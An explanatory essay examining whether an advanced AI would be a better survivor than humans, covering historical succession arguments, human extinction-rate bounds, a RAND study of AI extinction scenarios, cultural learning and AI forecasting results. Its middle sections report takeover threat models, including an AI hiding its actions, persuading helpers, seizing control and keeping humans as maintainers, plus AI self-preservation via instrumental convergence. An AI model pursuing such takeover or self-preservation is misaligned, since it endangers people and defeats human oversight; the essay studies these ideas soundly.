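# Would an advanced general AI be a better survivor than humans?

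## The argument and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly all the cognitive tasks that people can. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Both terms describe thinking and don't imply a body, a power supply or any wish to go on existing.

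Some writers hold that an advanced general AI would be a better survivor than humanity. They argue that it would foresee dangers sooner, repair or copy itself where people would get sick and die, and make whatever it lacked from the materials around it. The idea is older than the computer, and its supporters have disagreed on many points, including whether it is bad news. The steps of the argument are as follows.

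1. The machine would predict the world better than humans do, and so would avoid more of what might destroy it.
2. It could repair itself and make copies of itself.
3. It could turn raw matter into whatever it needed, including energy, spare parts and new machines.
4. It would use these powers to persist.
5. Where its needs and human needs conflict, the better survivor wins.

If all five premises hold, machines displace humans. The five are less likely to hold together than any one is alone. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. This figure excludes other ways humans might lose, such as to machines that predict badly but exist in enormous numbers.

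The argument looks stronger than it is if the definition of AGI already includes its premises. Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, a magazine essay, begins by observing that all present software relies on people and would collapse if their culture did. It then describes AGI as a system that could defend itself against adversaries, perhaps even by "staffing and defending an entire robotic industrial stack". Such a system meets most of premises 2 to 4 by definition, without any evidence for them. Under the purely cognitive definition, those premises remain open, because a system could pass every intellectual test and still stop working soon after its technicians left.

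### What "survive" can mean

Survival means that a specified thing continues to exist over a specified time and range of hazards. The thing might be one machine, a lineage (AI systems related by copying, retraining or redesign), a species or a civilisation. People who argue about whether AI would "outlive us" often have different ones in mind.

Suppose a disease kills everyone who works at a data centre, and the building runs by itself for a month until a cooling pump fails. The AI system inside has outlasted all of its operators.

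If the company keeps copies of the system at other sites with healthy staff, the AI lineage and the human species both survive, and neither outlasts the other. If the disease is instead worldwide and spares one person in a thousand, about eight million people remain, scattered and hungry. They can still have children, but they cannot make computer chips. Every data centre shuts down within weeks or months, so the AI lineage ends and the human species survives. If the question is about civilisations, however, the result is closer to a draw, because the same disaster destroys the industrial civilisation that both humans and the AI depended on.

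The result also depends on when the comparison is made. If the disease killed everyone, the AI would still be working on day 20 but not on day 40. To last longer, it would have to be what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning systems with enough machinery of their own to keep running and multiplying if every human died.

A further difficulty is that a lineage can change a great deal. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Burden et al. also quote, reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than itself. Whether the first machine "survives" in its tenth redesign depends on what one counts as the survivor. The same choice arises for humans, and several of the writers below rely on it.

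Outlasting another party is different from dominating or displacing it. To outlast it is to exist after it is gone. To dominate it is to control the resources and decisions on which its future depends, as humans do with horses. To displace it is to cause its decline or disappearance by taking its place. A space probe drifting out of the solar system may outlast humanity without dominating anything. A virus could kill every human and then die out for lack of a host, so something can destroy humanity without being a good survivor. Premises 1 to 4, even if all true, establish only that a machine would last. The argument needs premise 5 to conclude that humans would lose because of that machine.

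### From Butler to Bach

The analogy between evolving species and evolving machines is almost as old as Darwin's theory. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, traces what may be the first published example to an 1860 passage about boats by the botanist Asa Gray. Three years later, the English writer Samuel Butler used the analogy to predict who would rule the earth.

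In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper signed "Cellarius", Butler argued that machines were improving by "gigantic strides" while animals and plants improved slowly. People also kept adding to the machines' power to regulate themselves, which he thought would one day serve them as intellect serves us. He had an early version of the repair premise too, asking "what machine dies entirely in every part at one and the same instant?", since the parts go into new machines. He expected that man would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

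Butler was explicit that machines would dominate humans without displacing them. He expected humans to go on living, probably in greater comfort, since the machines would need people to feed them, mend them and build their young. If mankind came to an end, he thought, the machines would be as badly off as people would be without animals, or worse. This dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and he noted that people had every reason to help them do so. Butler closes the letter by demanding "war to the death" against every machine. Officially he feared the outcome, but he also praises the machines' freedom from envy and bad conscience, so he was at least partly joking.

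In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, seriously forecast robots that would not depend on people. By about 2050, they "could replace human beings in every essential task", including running companies, research and manual work. He reasoned that humans pass on culture as well as DNA, and that culture changes far faster and increasingly passes through machines. He expected production to move into space, where machines work well and resources are greater, and the earth to become a nature reserve. "Meek humans would inherit the earth", while the machines took the rest of the universe. He therefore expected machines to dominate and outlast people without removing them.

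Moravec went further elsewhere. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he had written of a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change". An article based on a 1995 interview with him in *Wired*, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, describes machines turning into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and converting all the local materials into more machines. This is premise 3, applied to a world where pampered humans live among those materials. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his later book *Robot*, he conceded that the robots "could displace us from existence", perhaps quickly. He wrote that "tame" superintelligences might look after people for a while, but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones.

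This did not alarm him much, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children and thought it right for parents to "bow out" when they could no longer contribute. If robots belong to the human lineage, the lineage survives in them even if biological humans die out, and whether that counts as extinction depends on what the word means. People who do not regard robots as humanity's children will find the same forecast much less reassuring.

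Moravec expected robots with reptile-level senses and movement around 2000 to 2010, and human-level reasoning only in the 2030s. Instead, machine reasoning advanced well ahead of perception and movement. His 1991 paper gives the reason, which is that reasoning is much easier to build into a computer than perceiving and acting. A machine that predicts very well may therefore still be unable to change a fuse, so premise 1 can come true long before premises 2 and 3.

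Martin Rees, the British astrophysicist, predicts a similar future on physical grounds. In an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of "wet" brains, but not of silicon ones. Machines would not need the earth's biosphere either, and might do better in space. In Scientific American, he wrote that machines would take over from humans in perhaps one or two centuries, and that inorganic intelligence might then persist for billions of years. Most of this is about machines outlasting humans, and none of it involves competition for a shared resource. Machines that need neither air nor water can exist in more places, and so face a different range of hazards. Rees told Nautilus' *Humans Living on Mars May Not Be Human for Long* that settlers on Mars might begin the change by giving up flesh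 and blood, and that their electronic descendants would be "near immortal".

Rees welcomes the prospect, or at least finds grandeur in it. In a passage that OpenMind quotes, he suggests that humans may have "cosmic significance" for starting the transition. He was less enthusiastic about predictions of a faster transition. According to Burden et al., *Our Final Century* placed the technologists Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who expected a runaway acceleration of technology, at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

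Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, gives the most abstract version of the argument. It centers on agency, which he defined in The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI* as "the ability to change the future". Living things use agency to survive, or "to keep entropy at bay". Entropy is a measure of disorder, and bodies and machines fall apart unless something keeps using energy to maintain them. Agents differ in how long they can keep this up, which Bach calls the length of the game they play. In his view, the best agents play the longest possible game. His example of a short game, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, is a cancer, which grows until it kills the body it depends on.

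On this view, AI must compete to survive like everything else, and Bach thinks it could do so well. Humans adapt to new conditions as one generation dies and the next takes over, but a mind made entirely of software could become "infinitely adaptable" without dying. He expects humanity to do badly even without a rival, because people use up resources and cannot plan for consequences generations away. "Per default, we are dead", he said, though he declined to put a number on it. He also uses premise 1 to suggest that AI might improve human foresight enough to change this outlook.

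Bach is more optimistic than Moravec in some remarks about what follows and more worried in others. On the Fridman podcast he said AI would probably coexist with life and not completely displace it, and he called preventing AI "a very big sin". He told The Inside View that an AGI wiping out humanity in a hostile act was possible but not very likely. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics*, he said he saw no obvious reason why a mind that never died and could be everywhere at once would want competitors. He also wondered whether such minds might do better to sterilise the planet and cover it with solar cells, and said he did not know.

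In the same conversation, he made his most useful remark on premise 4, telling Aguirre that an AI "doesn't have to stick around", but that systems which persist tend to be ones that act as if they want to. This describes what an observer would find after a long time, once everything indifferent to its own existence has had time to vanish. It does not show that the next AGI someone builds will be one that persists.

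Some people have recently begun to treat succession as a design problem. The Trajectory's *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games* is an interview with Bach in the series "Worthy Successor", a phrase Moravec had used in 1991. The series discusses which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

### Versions with a leash, and a version with teeth

The scientist James Lovelock is known for Gaia theory, which treats the earth and its living things as one self-regulating system. In his book *Novacene*, he predicted an age of "cyborgs", his word for intelligent beings with no organic parts, in which machines would still need living things. The book extract in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* explains that the sun's heat threatens the cyborgs as well as us, and that organic life, including people, helps keep the planet cool. For that reason, he expected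 no war between cyborgs and humans. He repeated the point in Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, saying the cyborgs would have to join the cooling effort "in their own interests".

This reassurance resembles Butler's, with climate in place of factory labour, and is similarly conditional. Lovelock wrote that the cyborgs would need us "initially at least". According to Euronews (2019), he thought they might later spread mirrors over large areas of the earth to reflect heat, and replace plants with electronic equivalents. Oxygen would then plummet, and "organic Gaia will probably die". This undermines the reassurance, because cyborgs that can cool the planet themselves no longer need forests to do it. Mutual need protects the weaker party only until the stronger one finds a substitute. Lovelock was calm about this too, and wrote of humans as the cyborgs' parents.

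*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) presents the feared version of the argument and relies almost entirely on premise 5. Earlier writers on AI risk had mostly imagined a single AI optimising for a badly chosen goal. This paper compares AI agents to living things, and dangerous ones to an invasive species. If AI systems vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, natural selection will act on them whatever their designers intended, and they will conflict with human interests to some degree. Even this version includes outcomes short of extinction, since the paper warns against humans becoming "a second-class species", as in Butler's comparison with the horse and dog.

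### The successor argument in public debate

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025, provides evidence on how often people argue this way. The researchers took the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, and used language models to break each guest's opinions about AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately, and a third reconciled their answers. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and found nothing invented.

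Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two camps disagreed partly over whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. The most common pessimistic answer, found in seven chains of argument from six speakers, is that AI matches people across broad domains, people no longer contribute anything necessary, and AI takes over the dominant role on earth because it can replicate and operate independently or because it is the next stage of development. This is a minority argument even among pessimists; twice as many chains rested on a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

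In two further chains, two speakers argue something closer to Rees's view: machines can hibernate and repair themselves while humans are fragile, so over cosmic time the future belongs to machines. In four other chains, four optimistic speakers use the same premise about machines to argue that they will carry earthly life and the human legacy beyond the planet, even if biological humans die.

Guests also disputed each of the five premises separately. The table draws on Koçak and colleagues' catalogue. The numbers show how many chains included a claim like this as a step.

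| Premise | In support | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | A far more intelligent being can model and exploit lesser ones (6) | Complex systems resist computational shortcuts, so simple doom scenarios fail (3) |
| 2. Repair and copying | Machines can hibernate and repair themselves (2) | Current and near-future AI cannot sustain or reproduce itself without human infrastructure (1) |
| 3. Matter | AI with 3D printing could make synthetic life and send it to other planets (2) | The earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI (1) |
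| 4. Persistence | Pursuit of almost any goal often leads to self-preservation (14) | AI did not evolve, so it lacks a survival drive (6) |
| 5. Conflict | Selection favours the more capable and aggressive (2) | Rival AIs would hold one another in check (3) |

These numbers measure how often one host's guests made an argument, not how good it is, and Bach is among the guests. The study is more informative about why the two sides disagree. Koçak and colleagues traced each clash over existential risk to its roots, and found that about 40 per cent of those roots were disagreements about what causes what, 26 per cent were about forecasts and only 11 per cent were about values. They describe the protector-or-successor question as a conflict of evaluations as well as forecasts. Two people can agree, for example, that machines will be here in a million years and humans will not, and still disagree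 about whether anything of ours will have survived.

Premises 1, 2 and 3 concern ability, and measurement and engineering can settle much of what they claim. Premise 4 concerns motive. People usually support it with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share sub-goals such as staying in existence. Premise 5 concerns competition. The closest scientific result is competitive exclusion, the ecological principle that if the same resource limits two populations in the same way, one of them eventually disappears.

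## How durable humans are

The human species is much harder to kill off than any one person. More than eight billion people live across almost every climate on land. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that by 5,000 years ago humans had settled virtually every habitat on land except Antarctica and some islands. No other land vertebrate has such a wide range. People also eat a huge variety of plants and animals, so the failure of one crop does not starve everyone. Their bodies close wounds and fight infections without a technician, and two fertile adults with enough food can produce a new person without a factory.

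To drive humans extinct, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in all those places and leave the few survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) adds that it would also have to overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it.

### What the fossil record implies

More than 99 per cent of all species that have ever lived are extinct, so humans cannot take survival for granted. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the danger from nature using only the length of time that humans have already lasted. That length of time reflects every natural hazard, known or unknown, whereas adding up the probabilities of listed hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would leave out any that nobody has thought of.

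If the species faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, μ, its probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the probability of lasting 200,000 years, roughly the age of some early modern human fossils from Ethiopia, would be e⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million. Humans did last that long, so a risk this high is very hard to believe.

To turn this into a bound, they compared each possible rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, at which humans would almost certainly have survived until now. Their most cautious cut-off is the rate at which survival is a million times less likely than under the baseline. Solving e^(−μt) = 10⁻⁶ for 200,000 years gives μ = 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. A looser cut-off, at which survival is ten times less likely, gives 1 in 87,000. Both bounds are lower if the record starts earlier.

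| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk almost certainly below | Yearly risk probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 22,800 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

The lowest of these figures amounts to a risk of about 0.01 per cent per century.

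One objection is that humanity's long survival may be poor evidence of its durability, because only species that survive can study their own record. If science takes a long time to develop, any species that makes this calculation will find that it has survived for a long time, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by treating the arrival of scientific observers as a random event. Even when they assumed that observers would take billions of years to arrive on average, their upper bounds on the extinction rate rose by less than a factor of two.

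In a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science have to do so quickly. If species typically die out after 1,000 years, those that develop science will usually have done so within about 1,000 years, so they will have a short history, whereas humans have a long one.

The objection works only if early science is practically impossible. If every species needed exactly 195,000 years to develop science, any observer would be certain to find that their species had survived at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years of the human record would count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed timetable is implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

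Other species provide a more direct check, because their extinctions have little to do with whether anyone is here to count them. Fossil estimates of the extinction rate for mammals go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. Species on the human branch of the family tree lasted a median of about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Both figures are consistent with the bounds. Humans may do better than a typical mammal because they are numerous, widespread and able to eat many kinds of food, but they also have large bodies and breed slowly, which are sometimes associated with a higher risk of extinction.

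The bounds cover only natural risks that have stayed level or fallen. They exclude nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. Bach's claim that humanity is dead "per default" is also about what people do to themselves, so the bounds do not contradict it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that old hazards now strike a civilisation with new weaknesses. The fossil record also contains a precedent, because our own lineage probably drove some other human species extinct. Their long record of surviving natural hazards did not show how they would fare against a new competitor.

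The same formula establishes almost nothing about machines. Electronic computers have existed for about 80 years, so at the looser cut-off their record rules out only yearly risks above about 3 per cent, and people maintained them throughout. Machines may be very durable, but their history is not enough to show it.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* was published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Humans, Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". The team looked for a counterexample involving nuclear war, pathogens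 or changes to the climate, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as one. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and set aside whether it would try.

Researchers found no plausible way for an AI to kill every human with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors.

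The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. (If 5,000 survivors increased by 1 per cent a year, they would have eight billion descendants in about 1,400 years.) But the team thought engineered diseases could probably come closer to total lethality. The main obstacle would then be reaching the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as concluding of this scenario that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

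Ordinary global warming also failed the test, since people could move towards the poles. But someone could make the whole planet uninhabitable by deliberately releasing enough of certain much stronger greenhouse gases. According to the passages in The Sociable, the RAND team called this "a true extinction threat" and said it might falsify their hypothesis, but they could not say how AI would be instrumental in it.

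They concluded that an AI would need four capabilities, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- an objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer concluded that each scenario would be "immensely challenging" to carry out, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone. Human toughness accounts for only part of the difficulty. People are too numerous and spread out for the nuclear scenario to kill everyone, and this also makes the disease scenario hard, but it wouldn't help them on a planet too hot to live on. The obstacle to making the planet that hot is the need to run a vast industrial operation in secret, which a more capable AI might manage.

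The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had used the wrong test, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that took control by similar means could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also saw no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that human researchers had thought of.

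Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad dangers: loss of control and people using powerful AI as a weapon. The article followed public warnings by Anthropic researchers that AI might kill off humanity within a decade.

Dispersal protects people best against a sudden blow, so it is much weaker protection than RAND's analysis suggests if the Observatory is right about the order of events. An AI in control could also keep people working as its maintainers until it had replacements for them, so it would not need RAND's fourth capability at the start. But this reply assumes that the AI already has control, and Rotterdam is a poor guide to how an AI would gain it, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country and did not need them to keep it running. RAND's finding is therefore still informative about an AI that attacks before it has control.

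### Is it better to be smart?

The successor argument rests on the assumption that greater intelligence makes a better survivor. Mayr and Sagan disagreed about a similar assumption in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), while discussing whether to search for extraterrestrial civilisations. Sagan, an astronomer, accepted that evolution does not plan ahead, but he saw a general trend towards intelligence in the fossil record and thought it usually "better to be smart than to be stupid".

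Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, answered that life on earth refutes this. He estimated that as many as 50 billion species may have existed, of which only one developed the intelligence needed for a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, evolved independently scores of times. He suggested that either natural selection does not favour high intelligence or such intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire, partly because brains need a great deal of energy.

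Bacteria are the best example on his side. For about two billion years all life consisted of bacteria and similar simple cells, which thrived even though none of their lineages produced intelligence. Some living cyanobacteria look much like fossils from hundreds of millions of years ago, and the group's oldest known fossils date from about 3.5 billion years ago.

Sagan replied that such cells are our ancestors, so some of their descendants did become smart. He also thought Mayr was using the earth's history selectively, because if one planet's history can show that intelligence is rare among species, it can also show that a planet can produce intelligence with five billion years to spare. He argued that asteroids eventually destroy any civilisation without the technology to detect and divert them, so natural selection favours those that have it. Mayr called this unrealistic and asked how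 surviving one impact would select anyone for skill in electronics.

Most of this concerns how often intelligence evolves, which matters little for AI because engineers are building it. We cannot tell from Mayr's 50 billion species whether intelligent species last longer than others, because only one has been intelligent and it still exists. Bacteria are more relevant. They have persisted because they are extremely numerous, reproduce fast and can live on what is around them. In the terms of the successor argument, they fit premises 2 and 3 well but have almost nothing of premise 1. The comparison slightly overstates their durability, since "bacteria" covers a vast number of species, many of which have presumably disappeared. A very intelligent machine that could not reproduce would lack most of what has helped bacteria survive.

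Sagan's asteroid example shows how intelligence can help a species survive. In 1996 he put the chance of a civilisation-destroying impact in the following century at about 1 in 2,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a recent estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an asteroid more than a kilometre wide, now that astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 per cent of them. The two figures may not describe exactly the same event, but better prediction has clearly lowered the estimated risk without anyone having to deflect an asteroid. If one had been on course to hit us, the warning would have helped only a species that could build rockets.

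### Brains, culture and copying

Boyd and colleagues question whether individual intelligence explains even human success. If it did, clever people should be able to work out how to live in unfamiliar places. In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out to find the North-West Passage with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. The crew had about two years to learn to live there, but failed. All 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd notes in *Culture* that the Inuit had raised their children in the region for at least 700 years.

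Starting in 1903, Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He sought out the local Inuit, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived. Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit but lacked the knowledge that generations of Inuit had built up.

Such knowledge can also disappear. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older, more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows but could not make them. They went without for about 40 years, while their numbers fell, until migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools. This makes RAND's few thousand hypothetical survivors look less secure, because they could keep the species alive but lose much of the knowledge that helps it survive.

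Individual reasoning does matter. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, recruited 300 students to play a 45-minute computer game in which they combined materials into tools and used the tools to make totem poles. Of those who played alone, 18 per cent built a totem pole. In groups of six whose members could see how the others had made their discoveries, 87 per cent did, and the average score was eight times as high. But software bots that tried combinations at random in groups of six scored only about half as much as a person playing alone. Sharing helped far more when players made good guesses than when they guessed at random.

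AI systems look well placed to benefit from this. A trained model's knowledge is stored in a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy exactly. *Time Without Death* (2026) describes machine reproduction as replication for this reason, and contrasts the lossless archives of self-improving agents with the irreversible losses between human generations. As long as one readable copy and a computer that can run it survive, an AI lineage need not lose its knowledge as the Polar Inuit did. Accurate copying also matters in theory. In simulations that began with widespread social learning, *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* found that social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85 per cent faithful.

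However, copying alone does not produce new knowledge, and evolutionary models show that it can leave a population no better off. Imitating others takes less effort than finding things out, so imitators spread while they are rare. As they become common, they increasingly copy other imitators, whose information may be outdated because the world has changed. They stop spreading when outdated information harms them as much as learning for themselves would. The population then does no better than one without imitators, a result called Rogers' paradox. Boyd and colleagues argue that culture avoids this problem when people copy selectively, choose successful teachers and add improvements of their own.

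Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, applies the paradox to AI models that learn from text written by earlier models. If one generation holds a share q of the facts correctly, the next generation holds

q′ = φ + (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)q

Here φ is the share of facts that fresh evidence supplies, σ is the accuracy of copying and u is the share of facts that change between generations. If copying is perfect, 1 per cent of facts change each generation and there is no fresh evidence, only half of the original knowledge is still true after about 70 generations. If fresh evidence supplies 10 per cent of the facts each generation, the correct share instead settles at about 92 per cent.

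A model trained on another model's output is far from a perfect copy. Le trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each new model on text from the previous one. After twelve generations, the training text had lost four-fifths of its rarer words. When a tenth of each generation's text came fresh from the book, the text kept about half of them. A larger model, OPT-125m, kept 59 per cent after ten generations without fresh text, probably because each generation started again from the same pretrained weights.

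An AI lineage that copied its files exactly would avoid this loss, but its knowledge would still go out of date. To cope with new hazards, it would have to investigate the world itself or rely on people who do. It would probably need variety as well. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* names diversity, sociality and faithful copying as three influences on innovation. In the totem game, groups of six that Derex and Boyd divided into partly connected pairs scored about as well as fully connected groups, and every player built a totem. A million identical copies of one model might be much less inventive than one would expect from such a large group.

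### Which hazards hit which side

The table compares the direct effects on people and electronics. A pandemic or famine could still stop the machines indirectly, by removing the people who maintain them. The review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins is the source for the pandemic and famine figures and for the effects of lost trade on cities. A geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that follows an eruption on the sun.

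| Hazard | People | Electronics | Hit harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | The 1918 influenza killed 1 to 5 per cent of the world's population; epidemics after European contact killed an estimated 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas | No direct effect | People |
| Famine | One estimate puts deaths from a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, with the crop failures that follow, above five billion; other modellers expect milder effects | No direct effect | People |
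| Geomagnetic storm | The atmosphere protects people on the ground, who suffer mainly from power cuts | Surges in long power lines can damage transformers, and satellites can fail | Electronics |
| Vacuum and radiation | Without protection, a person in a vacuum passes out within seconds and dies within minutes | Specially built hardware can work in space for decades, though radiation corrupts memory and wears out chips | People |
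| Loss of trade | Cities would quickly become uninhabitable without food and power, but some farming communities could carry on | Machines run until parts fail, and replacing advanced chips requires suppliers in many countries | People in number of deaths; electronics in ability to recover |

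## How far prediction can reach

A forecast helps something survive by giving it time to respond, so an effective response must exist and the warning must come before that response has to start. Suppose that evacuating a coastal town takes 60 hours. A hurricane forecast that becomes reliable 48 hours before landfall comes too late for some residents. One that becomes reliable at 72 hours is early enough to save everyone, so extending it to 96 hours saves no more lives. An extra day of warning can therefore save many lives or none, depending on how long the response takes. Even if the AI in the data centre with the failing cooling pump predicted the failure to the hour, it would still stop running unless it could get the pump replaced.

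More accurate probabilities also help only when they change a decision. A precaution that uses resources worth c to prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above c/L. If survival is the goal, destruction is an enormous loss, so c/L is small for most precautions. A machine that estimates a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed should already be acting, and it gains little from learning that the true figure is 62 per cent. Good forecasting is more valuable for dangers that look negligible. If c/L is 1 per cent, the precaution is worth taking against a 2 per cent risk but not against a 0.5 per cent risk.

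People often ignore good warnings. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, recalls that Israel's military intelligence chief was certain in 1973 that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, concludes that AI cannot open closed minds. This is a good argument against expecting AI advisers to save governments from surprise. The argument is weaker for a machine that acts on its own forecasts, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone, although Brenner adds that a machine with a point of view can be surprised too.

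### Machines against expert forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records at predicting world events, such as elections, wars and economic figures. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with them. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. A computer generates the others from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict. Scoring is based on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

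Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best language model scored 0.102, which was 0.017 behind the superforecasters. That gap equalled about a year of AI progress, so the institute extrapolated that language models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

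AI systems matched the superforecasters sooner than the central estimate. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the data questions.

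The human forecasts are the weak point in this comparison. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses statistical adjustments to compare them with AI forecasts on different questions. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that this measures AI systems against human performance at a single point in time. The institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Part of the human sample is also small. According to *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's published data, the superforecasters' market score is based on 57 resolved questions but counts as much toward their overall score as the score from their 521 data questions.

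Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving professional forecasters and bots the same questions at the same time. Ten professionals form one team and the ten best bots form the other. In the spring 2026 tournament, the teams shared 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero would mean that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

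| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figures are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The professionals' lead was so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots, the team's score fell to −12.08, because most of them were less skilled than the top ten. Exact copies of the best bot would all be equally skilled, but they would tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their answers would not help much either.

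The machines have a much clearer lead in speed. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked an AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7 per cent, citing 212 sources, after five minutes and at a cost of $8 (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). A rival system answered 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster answered 5 to 10 per cent. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the company behind the rival system, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

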